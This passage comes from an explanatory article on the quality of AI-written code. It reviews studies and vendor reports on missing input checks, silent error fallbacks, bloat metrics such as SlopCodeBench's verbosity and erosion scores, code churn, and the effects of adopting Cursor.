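Its comparison between languages is more relevant to hidden failures. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the space set aside for it, made up 44% of runtime errors in Rust and only 4% to 5% in the other languages. Rust checks for overflow in its debugging mode and stops the program, while C, C++ and Java normally carry on with a wrong number. Mistakes in reading input followed a similar pattern, causing about a quarter of runtime errors in Java and 22% in Rust, but 4% or less in C and C++.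 The usual input functions in C and C++ can skip a mismatch and pass on incorrect values. A low crash count can therefore mean that errors are going unreported.

Newer models may do better. GPT-oss:120b, the most recent of the seven, had 132 runtime errors in Java with ordinary prompts, compared with 345 for GPT-4.1-mini and 924 for Qwen2.5:14b.

Li, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-Generated Code*, looked for missing checks directly. They gave four small models 230 Java tasks from real open-source projects and compared the models' code with the original human code. On average, 43.1% of the model-written functions that compiled scored as less robust than the human versions, 42.9% as equal and 14.1% as more robust.

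The score needs care, because it rewards any extra condition. The researchers extracted every simple true-or-false test from both versions, such as `x > 5`. If *A* is the set of tests in the model's code and *B* the set in the human code, then:

score = (tests in both + tests only in *A*) / (tests in *B*) − 1

Code with a negative score counts as less robust. Every check in *A* either appears in *B* or doesn't, so the numerator is the number of checks in *A*. The score therefore depends only on how many checks the two versions contain, not on whether they are the right ones. If a human wrote two necessary checks and a model replaced them with three pointless ones, the model's code would score 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 and count as more robust.

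The 400 low-scoring functions that the researchers read by hand provide better evidence. About 90% of the problems in them were missing conditions, most often a missing check for null, Java's marker for "no object". Around 70% of the problems were at the first line of the function, where programmers normally check the arguments. The researchers had selected these functions for having fewer conditions than the human code, so the 90% figure applies to that group, not to model-written code generally.

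The researchers also tried to fix the problem by making the models more likely to write `if`, but a general push for more checks can overshoot. In the smaller Qwen model, it raised the average number of conditions per function from 1.97 to 5.40, compared with 2.03 in human code, and the share of tasks that passed their tests fell from 39.1% to 37.0%. Some other models passed slightly more tests with the researchers' methods, so extra conditions are not always harmful.

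All four models date from 2024 and have fewer than eight billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They used exception handlers in about 1% to 3% of functions, roughly as often as the human programmers did. At least on single Java functions, these models show no sign of the excessive exception handling that Karpathy complained about in 2025.

### CodeRabbit's figures, and a confusing summary

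CodeRabbit's *Our new report* (2025) compares 470 open-source pull requests, of which it classed 320 as written with AI and 150 as human. CodeRabbit sells an AI code-review tool, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The report states that gaps in error handling were nearly twice as common in the AI group, and gives missing null checks, early returns and guardrails as examples.

A later post, Stack Overflow's *Are bugs and incidents inevitable with AI coding agents?* (2026), which CodeRabbit sponsored, instead reports missing checks in AI code, but its wording is misleading. It says AI pull requests are "almost twice as likely to check for errors and exceptions", which literally means that AI code contains more checks. The sentence appears in a list of problems with AI code, however, and CodeRabbit's original summary makes clear that the checks were missing, so citing the sentence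 as evidence of over-defensive code reverses the result. Help Net Security's *AI code looks fine until the review starts* also reports that these gaps nearly doubled.

Even if the finding points in the right direction, it deserves caution because it comes from a vendor, CodeRabbit, that benefits if readers conclude that AI code needs more review. CodeRabbit inferred authorship from visible signs of AI use and concedes that some "human" pull requests may have involved AI too. It also counted problems per pull request, not per line, so if the AI changes were larger, they had more room for problems of every kind.

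### Guarded inside, open at the edge

Too many safeguards and too few can occur in the same program. This invented code takes an order from a web form:

```python
def order_total(form):
    quantity = int(form["quantity"])
    return line_total(quantity, Decimal("19.90"))

def line_total(quantity, price):
    if quantity is None or price is None:
        return 0
    try:
        return quantity * price
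    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The second function has two safeguards, and neither does anything useful. `int` either produces a whole number or raises an exception, so the quantity can't be missing, and multiplying it by a fixed price won't fail. But a customer can enter -5, and the shop will calculate a total of minus 99.50, which a careless payment system might treat as a refund. One check at the boundary, where the data enters, fixes this:

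```python
def order_total(form):
    quantity = int(form["quantity"])
    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("Quantity must be at least 1")
    return quantity * Decimal("19.90")
```

The revised program is half as long and safer, although it has fewer safeguards than the original, which had two checks and a handler.

This pattern may arise because the two kinds of safeguard require different knowledge. A programmer can test for a missing value without knowing what the program is for, and the same lines fit almost any function. To reject a negative number, the programmer has to know that it is an order quantity, that it comes from an untrusted user, and that the shop handles returns elsewhere. A model working on one function may have none of this information. Ronacher's complaint about local reasoning fits this explanation, as does the earlier finding by Luo and colleagues that agents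 respond only weakly to evidence that a danger is absent.

The explanation is still a conjecture, because the studies of missing checks used older or smaller models than those that prompted most of the complaints about excess, and none counted both useless inner checks and missing outer ones in the same programs. A reviewer can still look for both in one pass, starting where data enters the program and following it inwards. If an order form accepts any number, a dozen tests for `None` deeper in the program don't make up for the missing check on the input, and they don't justify approving the change.

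## Measuring bloat in what a model writes

A reviewer can judge a single change by reading it, but comparing two models or checking whether a new instruction helped requires a measurement. The easiest measurements to collect are the share of tests passed and the number of lines, but both miss most of the problem.

Most bloat leaves a program's results unchanged, so tests don't detect it. The short and long versions of the exchange-rate lookup return the same rate for every valid currency as long as the service is running. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of techniques for improving model-written code, cites separate work on C# tasks in which correctness and structural quality had a correlation of only 0.075. A correlation of 0 means two measures have no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means they have a perfect one.

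A necessary time limit and a padding comment add equally to a line count. Code also scores better when it packs several statements into one line, which was Ronacher's complaint about GPT-6 Astra. Short code can still be hard to follow. Kadam quotes a comparison with reference solutions in which models "tend to produce code that is shorter yet more complicated". A silent fallback such as `or "USD"` adds no lines.

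Orlanski and colleagues built SlopCodeBench to measure how much of a model's code is redundant and how much of its complexity is concentrated in a few functions, both of which tests and line counts miss.

### How SlopCodeBench works

The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each divided into three to eight checkpoints, for a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a written specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and has to extend the program it left in the folder. It can't see the earlier conversation, so it has only the code to work from.

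In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. The first checkpoint covers only Python files and simple text patterns. The second adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds searches based on the structure of the code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the first version will have to rewrite it twice, while one that keeps the language-specific parts separate can add a language with fairly little work.

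The agent has to make that choice itself, because the specifications describe only what a user can observe, such as the program's commands and output. Orlanski and colleagues also hide the tests, since a visible test suite can reveal how its writers expect the code to be structured. In some earlier benchmarks, a reference solution replaces the agent's code between stages, or the agent starts from a project that people wrote. In both cases, the agent never has to build on its own early decisions.

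The researchers had 15 models write Python. In their standard prompt, they told the agent to implement a program that fully meets the specification and to keep a list of the libraries it needs. They didn't mention quality, so the results reflect what models do when nobody asks for tidy code.

The hidden tests cover the main features, finer details, error handling, and everything that earlier checkpoints required. No agent completed any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. That figure rises to 28.1% without the tests carried over from earlier checkpoints, and to 66.8% with only the tests of main features. Most of the code that the benchmark scores for quality is therefore faulty in some way, though the main features work in much of it.

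### Structural erosion, worked through

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. A function that runs straight from top to bottom has a complexity of 1, and each branch, such as an `if` or a loop, adds 1. Orlanski and colleagues combine this count with the function's length to give each function a "mass", then work out how much of the total belongs to functions with a complexity above 10:

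mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = (mass of functions with complexity above 10) / (mass of all functions)

The square root keeps length from dominating, so a function needs four times as many lines to double its mass but only twice the complexity. Take an invented program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the order | 4 | 16 | 4 × 4 = 16 |
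| Look up the price | 6 | 25 | 6 × 5 = 30 |
| Process the order | 15 | 100 | 15 × 10 = 150 |

Only the third function exceeds the threshold, so erosion is 150 / (16 + 30 + 150) = 150/196, or about 0.77. A developer changing this program will probably end up working in that 100-line function.

The threshold makes the score change abruptly. If someone splits the third function into two with a complexity of 8 each, neither exceeds 10 and erosion drops from 0.77 to zero. That drop is fair if the two functions do separate jobs, but an arbitrary split lowers the score just as much.

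Needless abstraction can also lower the erosion score, so a program can score better after becoming more bloated. Suppose an agent adds ten wrappers that only pass their arguments on, each with four lines and no branches. Each has a mass of 1 × 2 = 2, so the total mass rises to 216 and erosion falls to 150/216, or about 0.69.

### Verbosity, worked through

The verbosity score covers redundant code. It is the share of lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate code elsewhere in the program:

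verbosity = (lines that match a pattern, duplicate other code, or both) / (all lines)

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 patterns for ast-grep, a tool that searches the structure of code rather than its text. Verbosity is the fraction of a program's lines that match at least one pattern or are duplicates, with each line counted only once. If a program has 400 lines, of which 90 match a pattern, 70 are duplicates, and 20 are both, then 90 + 70 − 20 = 140 lines count, and verbosity is 140/400 = 0.35.

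A pattern can match code that copies a list item by item for no reason, but it can't match an unrequested feature, because that depends on what the user asked for. If the agent adds 100 neat, unrepeated lines for a feature nobody wanted, verbosity falls to 140/500 = 0.28. The score therefore measures how wastefully a program is written, but not whether the program should contain that code.

### Agents and human repositories

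For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues applied the same scores to 473 open-source Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks. They calculated averages from the latest version of each repository and trends from up to 30 randomly chosen commits (saved changes) in its history.

| Measure | Coding agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
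| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |
| Share in which verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

A step is one checkpoint for the agents and the interval between two sampled commits for the repositories. Agent code is about 2.3 times as verbose as human code and twice as eroded, and only 18 of the 473 repositories are more verbose than the average agent program. The gap is smaller in the last two rows. Human code also tends to become more verbose with age, nearly as often as agent code does, but by less per step.

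Repeated editing explains only part of the gap between agents and repositories. A problem has 5.4 checkpoints on average, so there are 4.4 steps after the first. At the average growth rates, those steps add about 0.12 to erosion and 0.06 to verbosity, while the gaps are 0.34 for erosion and 0.25 for verbosity. Most of the difference must therefore already be present in the first program the agent writes.

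Most of the bloat that accumulates afterwards is duplication, which grew by 96% over the problems, while the density of lines matching a wasteful pattern grew by only 0.3%. The agents seem to be equally wordy from start to finish, but copied code builds up when an agent handles a new requirement by repeating an old solution with small changes.

In a problem called forge, Claude Opus 4.7 first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, and its main function had 38 lines and a complexity of 13. By the eighth checkpoint, the model had replaced that tool with a hand-written loop. Seven options each had two nearly identical branches, one for a space before the value and one for an equals sign. The model never wrote a helper to handle all seven, and the function reached 240 lines and a complexity of 92.

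### How fair the comparison is

The ratio of growth rates between the agents' code and the human repositories, about five for erosion and between six and seven for verbosity, compares different kinds of work. The agents built small programs from scratch, to specifications that kept changing. People have maintained the repositories, in some cases for decades, with time to tidy up between features. Every agent step is a batch of new features, while a human "step" can be almost anything from a corrected typo to the months of work between two sampled commits. A fairer test would have programmers work through the same 36 problems.

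Program size could also affect erosion, because erosion is a share of total mass. If the three-function program above gained fifty simple functions with a mass of 16 each, its erosion would fall from 0.77 to 0.15 even if the complicated function stayed the same. But the repositories show little sign of this. Those with at least 10,000 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), which include some very large projects, average 0.37 for erosion, against 0.33 for those with fewer than 100. Verbosity is also similar, at 0.19 and 0.21, so the low human scores don't come only from famous, carefully polished projects.

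The choice of wasteful patterns introduces a subtler bias. The researchers based the patterns partly on verbose code they had seen agents write and on complaints from social media. A list built this way will catch more of the waste in agents' code than in human code, which is wasteful in different ways. The duplication half of the score doesn't depend on that list.

Duplication isn't always a mistake, however. Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library of AI models, has a verbosity of 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it has separate files for each model family and those files repeat one another. Ronacher's web framework Flask has a verbosity of 0.11 and an erosion of 0.21. A high score is a reason to look at the code, but it may reflect a design decision.

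Models surely wrote some of the recent code counted as human. Orlanski and colleagues compared each of 321 repositories before and after January 2024, when coding with models was becoming common. In the median repository, verbosity rose by 0.002 and erosion by 0.014, which is far too little to change the comparison with agents.

It is harder to show that these scores predict trouble. The researchers checked how each measure related to the agent's results at the next checkpoint:

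| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Structural erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.04 | 0.11 |
| Matches to wasteful patterns, per line | −0.05 | 0.15 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Total lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion barely correlates with whether the agent passes the next set of tests, and only weakly with the cost of the attempt. Changing the complexity threshold or the weight given to length made little difference. The plain line count predicts both outcomes better, but it may partly reflect how far the agent has got, since later checkpoints have more code and possibly harder requirements. Line count is a reasonable guide to how much an agent's work on the code will cost, even though it is a poor guide to whether the code is wasteful. Nobody in the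 study timed human developers making changes, so the scores could still matter a good deal to people.

### Do stronger models write more bloated code?

Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026), in *AI-Generated Smells*, claim that more capable models write increasingly bloated code. This is plausible, since a stronger model can think of more special cases and write code for each one. They looked for code smells, features of working code that suggest poor design, such as very long functions. Their evidence comes from two experiments.

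In the first study, five models attempted the same 90 programming-contest problems in Python, and a static analyser called PyExamine counted the code smells in their answers, whether or not the code worked. The clearest difference was in overlong functions ("long methods" in PyExamine). The second column below shows the results for a bare request, and the third shows the results for a longer prompt with coding standards and a template.

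| Source of the solutions | Long methods, bare request | Long methods, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 7 | 7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 11 | 13 |
| Human programmers | 1 | – |

The larger Qwen model wrote more long functions than the smaller one. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers describe as a state-of-the-art flagship, wrote fewer than the smaller Qwen model with the bare request. The counts are so small that a difference of 11 to 7 over 90 problems could easily be chance.

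Zhu and colleagues also found that long functions were particularly common in the larger models' failed solutions. On problems that defeated every model, the larger ones wrote extensive logic for unusual cases, while the smaller ones tended to submit short attempts that were nowhere near correct. A smaller model's low count of long functions therefore doesn't show that it writes cleaner code, since short failed attempts also keep the count low.

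The second experiment found a correlation of 0.94 between a program's total lines and its architectural smells, which are faults in how its parts depend on one another. The researchers call this a "Volume-Quality Inverse Law". However, all 20 programs came from a single model, Qwen-Coder 480B, working within MetaGPT, a system in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. The correlation therefore can't show whether strong models write worse code than weak ones.

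The correlation between program length and the raw number of smells may not show that quality falls as programs grow. If a model produced exactly one smell in every 200 lines, a 400-line program would have two and a 4,000-line program would have twenty. The correlation would be perfect, although the quality never changed. The number of smells per line would have to rise with length to show a decline.

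SlopCodeBench allows a more direct test, because every model got the same problems and the same prompt. This table compares successive models from three developers. "Solved" is the share of checkpoints at which a model passed all the new tests, not counting tests carried over from earlier checkpoints.

| Model | Solved | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.2 Codex | 21.9% | 0.50 | 0.73 |
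| GPT 5.3 Codex | 26.0% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| GPT 5.4 | 23.5% | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.5 | 28.1% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Opus 4.5 | 17.3% | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Opus 4.6 | 20.9% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Opus 4.7 | 20.9% | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 9.7% | 0.44 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.9% | 0.51 | 0.76 |

OpenAI's models solved more while their code became much less verbose and less eroded. Anthropic's Opus models and Moonshot's Kimi models also solved more, but their code got slightly worse on both measures. The rise from 0.43 to 0.48 across the Opus models is weaker evidence than the drop at OpenAI because it is small compared with the variation between checkpoints, which has a standard deviation of about 0.2.

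Stronger models appear to write somewhat leaner code only when GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 are included. Across all 15 models, the share of checkpoints solved has a correlation of about −0.37 with verbosity and −0.47 with erosion, calculated from the published averages. Without those two models, the correlations are 0.17 and 0.02, which for 13 models is no evidence of a relationship in either direction. Something OpenAI changed between GPT 5.3 Codex and GPT 5.4 seems to matter more than general ability.

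The models also ran in different harnesses (the programs that let a model read files and run commands), which could have affected the results. The harness made little difference for at least one model, Kimi K2.5, which scored 0.71 or 0.72 for erosion in each of three harnesses.

Earlier vendor research found no simple relationship either. *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, the study of Java warnings mentioned earlier, covers 4,442 assignments and comes from Sonar, which sells the SonarQube analyser it used. According to Kadam, the study found "no direct correlation" between the share of tasks a model solved and the number of issues in its passing solutions. Sonar also reported that one newer model passed more tests than its predecessor but produced more severe bugs. Sonar has a commercial interest in both findings because SonarQube looks for problems that tests miss.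 The models are also now old, with Claude Sonnet 4 among the newest.

Kadam's October 2026 comparison, the most recent, covers 13 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and several leading open-weight models. Models that scored higher on recent programming-contest problems tended to have fewer maintainability warnings per thousand lines of code (correlation −0.96). Models that solved more of the longer tasks in real repositories tended to show less erosion on SlopCodeBench (correlation −0.97). Both results contradict the idea that stronger models write worse code.

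The correlations are so strong partly because the models differ so much in ability. The three weakest solved 22% to 28% of the contest problems, the other open-weight models 41% to 62%, and the three closed models 67% to 70%. A comparison across that range shows that frontier models write cleaner code than much weaker ones, but not whether the next frontier model will write cleaner code than the current one. Stronger models' code still produces warnings. Opus 5.5 had about 21 per thousand lines, compared with 29 for the weakest of the four models that Kadam studied in most detail.

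Warnings per thousand lines can also hide bloat, because extra code increases the line count that the warnings are divided by. Suppose one model completes a task in 500 lines with 10 warnings, and another needs 1,000 lines and gets 12. The first has 20 warnings per thousand lines and the second has 12, so the second looks cleaner even though its code is twice as long and has more warnings in total. This could reconcile Kadam's result with the finding by Wang and colleagues that newer models tended to write longer patches. The erosion result doesn't have this problem in the same form, but it doesn't show whether redundant code also declines.

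Kadam scored the maintainability of every answer, whether or not it worked, so a short failed program could score well. That should have helped the weaker models, which fail more often, but they still scored worse.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that greater ability generally brings bloat. In the newest comparison, stronger models wrote code with fewer warnings and less concentrated complexity, and SlopCodeBench shows opposite trends for different developers as their models improve. Whether stronger models write more code than a task needs is a separate question, and some may well do so.

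### What the scores can't detect

None of these scores shows whether a fallback hides a failure. Here are two handlers for the exchange-rate lookup:

```python
except requests.Timeout:
    logger.warning("Rate lookup timed out")
    raise
```

```python
except requests.Timeout:
    logger.warning("Rate lookup timed out")
    return 1.0
```

The two handlers have the same number of lines and the same complexity, and neither duplicates any code. The first lets the checkout page detect that the lookup failed, but the second makes it charge the customer the wrong price. A program full of handlers like the second would get the same erosion score as one full of handlers like the first.

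A static analyser can search for handlers that return a constant and easily flag a broad `except Exception`. But a correct default and a harmful one can look identical in the code, and telling them apart requires knowing what the constant means to the caller. Fallbacks with no handler, such as `rates.get(target, 1.0)`, are even harder to distinguish from legitimate defaults.

Some scores improve when safeguards are removed. The check that rejects a negative quantity on the order form adds a branch, so removing it makes the function simpler by every measure of complexity. Kadam cites an extreme case in which practically empty output received a perfect score on a standard maintainability index and had no code smells. Any team that uses such a score as a target needs to check separately that the program still works correctly.

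Static analysers also raise false alarms. Zhu and colleagues discarded two of PyExamine's categories for the contest problems after checking its warnings by hand. In one, the tool had flagged frequent use of `range`, the ordinary way to write a counting loop in Python.

LLM judges have so far been unreliable at scoring code quality, although they can at least consider what a comment or a default value means. In one benchmark that Kadam describes, their readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python. In another study, every judge changed its scores after superficial edits such as renaming variables or adding comments, and a judge whose scores change when comments are added is poorly suited to measuring padding.

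In this research, SlopCodeBench's error-handling tests come closest to testing for hidden failures. They check how a program behaves when something goes wrong, such as when it receives invalid input. Agents passed 80.1% of these tests at the start of the problems and 62.2% at the end, so error handling got worse as the programs grew. However, the pass rate doesn't separate silent fallbacks, where the program carries on with a made-up value, from crashes and wrong messages.

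To measure silent fallbacks directly, an evaluator would make operations fail on purpose, one at a time, and record what the caller receives. If 20 forced failures produced 14 clear errors and 6 normal-looking results, up to 30% of the failures would be hidden. Someone would still have to read those 6 cases to find out which defaults were legitimate.

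## Tracking maintainability and churn after the code is merged

SlopCodeBench shows how a program changes when an agent keeps extending it alone. In a real project, people also review the code, delete some of it and write their own around it. A team that wants to know what coding models are doing to its codebase therefore has to follow the merged code for months:

1. Identify the changes that a model helped to write.
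2. Choose something to compare them with.
3. Record analyser warnings, complexity, duplication and churn at regular intervals.

Researchers have made different choices at each step, which probably explains some of the conflicts between their results.

### Identifying AI-assisted changes

Most code has no record of what wrote it, so researchers look for traces. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, searched the commit records kept by the version-control system Git. Some coding tools add labels there, such as an Anthropic email address or a line naming the tool as co-author. These labels are reliable. The researchers checked 100 by hand and confirmed all but one, which belonged to a repository that no longer existed. But the method misses code pasted from a chat window, and a labeled commit may still contain human edits.

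*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) searched code for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT". This method finds pasted code, but only from people who chose to mention that it was AI-generated, and they may not be typical.

In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) searched for the configuration files of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. These files identify whole projects where somebody tried Cursor, rather than single changes, and they don't show how much of the code Cursor wrote.

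Asking the developers is easier, as DX does at more than 500 organisations in *AI-generated merged code holds steady at ~30%*. But an answer like "about 30%" is a guess, and it can't be used to link a particular warning to a model. A team can avoid most of these problems by having its tools sign every commit from the start.

### Choosing a comparison

Human code has problems too, so a count of the problems in AI-assisted code can't show whether people would have done better. Liu and colleagues chose not to compare the two, because commits without an AI signature may also contain AI code. Their figures can show which problems enter a project and how many remain.

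Comparing files within one project removes the differences between projects. Mao and colleagues paired each AI file with two human files from the same repository, in the same language and, where possible, within 20% of its length. The AI files were still a third longer on average (257 lines against 193), so the length matching must often have failed. Matching files also cannot correct for how people choose which jobs to give a model.

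A team can instead compare its own work before and after adopting AI. *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026), from the vendor Faros, compares quarters of low and high AI use within the same companies. This comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes between those quarters, such as a new product or a round of hiring.

He and colleagues addressed this with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Suppose a project has 100 warnings when it adopts Cursor and 150 six months later, while similar projects without Cursor go from 100 to 115. The adopter would probably have reached about 115 anyway, so the estimated effect is a 30% increase (150/115) rather than 50%.

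The calculation assumes that the two groups would have followed similar trends if nobody had adopted Cursor. No one can observe that, so the researchers could only compare the trends before adoption, and they found no significant difference.

### What churn does and doesn't show

Code churn is the share of new lines that someone changes or deletes soon after they were written, often within two weeks. People tend to read high churn as a sign of poor code that needed fixing. An invented example shows why that can be wrong:

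| Case | New lines | Revised within two weeks | Churn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature without padding | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| The same feature plus 300 padding lines that nobody touches | 1,300 | 55 | 4.2% |
| The padded feature, after a developer deletes the padding in the first week | 1,300 | 355 | 27.3% |

The padding lowers the churn percentage even though it makes the code worse. Deleting it restores the original code but raises churn to five times its original level. Reporting the number of revised lines beside the percentage shows that the padding did not reduce the need for revision, since 55 lines needed it either way. Only reading the changes can show that the other 300 were a clean-up.

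Hidden failures also distort churn. If a missing exchange rate crashes the checkout page, someone will fix the code within days, and those lines count as churn. If the code defaults to a rate of 1.0 instead, nobody notices and the lines stay unchanged.

Much of the public discussion of churn goes back to GitClear, a company that measures changes to code. *Coding on Copilot*, by its founder Harding (2024), analysed 153 million lines changed from 2020 to 2023. It counted lines that developers reverted or rewrote within two weeks, and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. This projection was not a measurement of AI-written code. In LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026), Harding describes the latest increase in churn as modest.

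A more recent comparison in GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics* found that heavy AI users generated nine times as much churn as non-users, but also 4 to 10 times as much durable code. Relative to durable code, their churn was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users, so the comparison doesn't establish whether heavy AI use goes with proportionally more waste. GitClear cautions that the productivity gap partly reflects which developers use AI most.

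The two-week window could also miss much of the rework. Mao and colleagues counted later edits to the AI and human code in their sample. After 7 days, the difference was small and mostly disappeared in the matched comparisons. After 90 days, developers had edited 2.0% of the AI files and 0.3% of the human ones. More than 90% of the revised lines in the AI code came after the first week.

The difference in commit size makes it rash to conclude that AI code needs seven times as much repair. The human files came from commits that changed 345 files on average, compared with 93 for the AI files. Commits that change hundreds of files are often bulk imports or reorganisations, and people may have little reason to edit an imported file again. Even among the AI files, 98% were not edited for 90 days.

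### Cursor's short burst of speed

He et al., at Carnegie Mellon University, studied 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of three contributors and 51 stars. They matched each project with three that never adopted Cursor, had the same main language and had developed similarly over the preceding six months. Some adopters shared a match, so the comparison group contained 1,380 projects. The monthly data ran until August 2025.

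The table gives the average difference between the adopters and what the model predicted for them without Cursor.

| Measure | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added | +28.6% | Yes |
| Analyser warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Code complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The gain in speed was brief. Projects added roughly three to five times as many lines as expected in the first month, and the gain had vanished after the second. The increases in warnings and complexity persisted. (The paper's discussion puts the rise in complexity at about 25%, but the table of results gives 41.6%.)

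Complexity here means cognitive complexity, a SonarQube score for how hard code is to follow, summed over the whole codebase. This total and the number of warnings both tend to grow with the codebase, so the researchers fitted a second kind of model that accounted for each project's size and earlier scores over time. In that model, adopting Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but still raised complexity by 9%.

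That 9% is the study's closest evidence of bloat, because it suggests code that is more complicated than the project's size would predict. It could reflect needless branches, but also features that are harder to build. Most of the extra warnings seem to come from having more code. They cover reliability, security and maintainability together, so they are weak evidence of padding and don't measure swallowed errors specifically.

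Several checks support the view that Cursor caused the changes. Warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor configuration also made at least 80% of the commits. The results also held, though less strongly, in projects that stayed very active, so abandoned projects don't fully explain them.

The reason the speed gain faded is less clear. In the second model, accumulated complexity appears to slow later work, but complexity would have to rise by around 300% to cancel the initial gain, far more than it did. The researchers think many developers may have become frustrated and stopped using the tool. Output remained higher in months when someone was still adjusting the Cursor configuration.

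The comparison projects may have used ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, so the study estimates the effect of adding Cursor to ordinary practice, not the effect of using AI versus no AI. It also covers only tools from 2024 and 2025, and Cursor made its agent mode the default only in February 2025, near the end of the adoption period. Companies that require code review might see a different pattern.

### Longer functions, more copying, less reuse

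Mao and colleagues compared 19,816 AI files with 36,467 human ones. The AI functions averaged 8.2 statements, compared with 5.6 for the human functions, and had slightly deeper nesting. Comments made up 18% of the code in both groups, so they don't explain the extra length. Cyclomatic complexity was nearly the same, at 2.62 for the AI code and 2.47 for the human code.

This looks like mild bloat, but the evidence is mixed. The human functions are larger by another of the paper's measures, which counts the elements in each function's syntax. The study also can't show whether the longer functions did more. Many of the differences are statistically significant mainly because the sample is huge.

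GitClear's figures concern changes over time. Its 2026 analysis with GitKraken, which makes tools for working with Git, covers 623 million code changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev reports these results:

| What GitClear tracked | Change |
|---|---|
| Duplication: five or more consecutive repeated lines | Up 81% |
| Moved code, which GitClear treats as a sign of refactoring and reuse | Down 70% |
| Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | Down 74% |
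| Calls to other functions in new commits | Down 35% |

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does. In these figures, developers increasingly write new code instead of adapting what they have. Harding's example is a project that ends up with five slightly different implementations of the same thing. Such duplication is bloat, but neglect of old code is a broader maintenance problem that would exist even if every new line were necessary.

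Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. GitClear sells a platform for measuring software development, and GitKraken (2026) offers customers duplication and rework figures as measures of AI's impact. Kadam classifies GitClear's earlier analysis as grey literature, which has weaker methodological guarantees than academic work.

The trend also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. GitClear's slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) take yearly AI adoption from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, so they compare two trends without linking AI use to individual commits. The 2026 analysis estimates that a quarter of commits were AI-assisted. As a rough check, if those commits moved no code, the other commits moved as much as before, and both kinds were equally large, moved code would fall by 25% rather than the reported 70%.

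If moved code is measured as a share of changed lines, as in GitClear's earlier work, AI-assisted commits would need to contain 70% of all changed lines to account for the whole drop. These commits may be far larger than human ones, or many may be unlabeled. Developers may also be refactoring less for other reasons, such as having less time and staff for maintenance. The published figures don't show which of these explanations apply.

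The company's earlier reports show a similar trend but are hard to combine into one series. In its Atlas, moved code falls from 25% of changes in 2021 to below 10% by 2025. LeadDev reported an eightfold rise during 2024 in blocks that duplicate adjacent code. An eightfold rise in one year is hard to reconcile with a rise of only 81% between 2023 and 2026, unless the definition or the sample changed.

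Other studies don't confirm the surge in copying. He et al. found no significant change in duplication after projects adopted Cursor. Mao et al. found a smaller share of duplicate lines in AI files (18.7%) than in human files (25.9%), and most of that gap came from copying between files. A single file requested from ChatGPT may be unlike the rest of the project, while an agent that works in the same codebase for months has more chances to duplicate code, as agents did in SlopCodeBench. Nobody has tested that explanation on merged code, so a team should measure its own duplication before assuming it has risen.

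### Error handling in merged code

Liu and colleagues made the largest direct count of broad exception handlers. They ran static analysers on the files in 302,600 signed AI commits before and after each change and recorded the warnings that appeared on changed lines. The commits came from 6,299 projects with at least 100 stars and from five assistants, including Claude, Copilot and Cursor.

The analysers reported 484,366 new issues. The most common was broad exception handling, with 41,374 cases, all in Python. It made up 8.5% of all issues and 14.9% of those in Python, ahead of unused arguments and undefined names. In one change to ArchiveBox, a web-archiving program, Claude Code wrapped the step that loads saved data in a bare `except:` followed by `pass`, so a damaged file would produce no error.

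The count can include legitimate handlers as well as harmful ones. The researchers checked a sample covering all issue types and found that about 14% were false alarms. The ranking also has no human comparison, so it can't show that models write broad handlers more often than people do.

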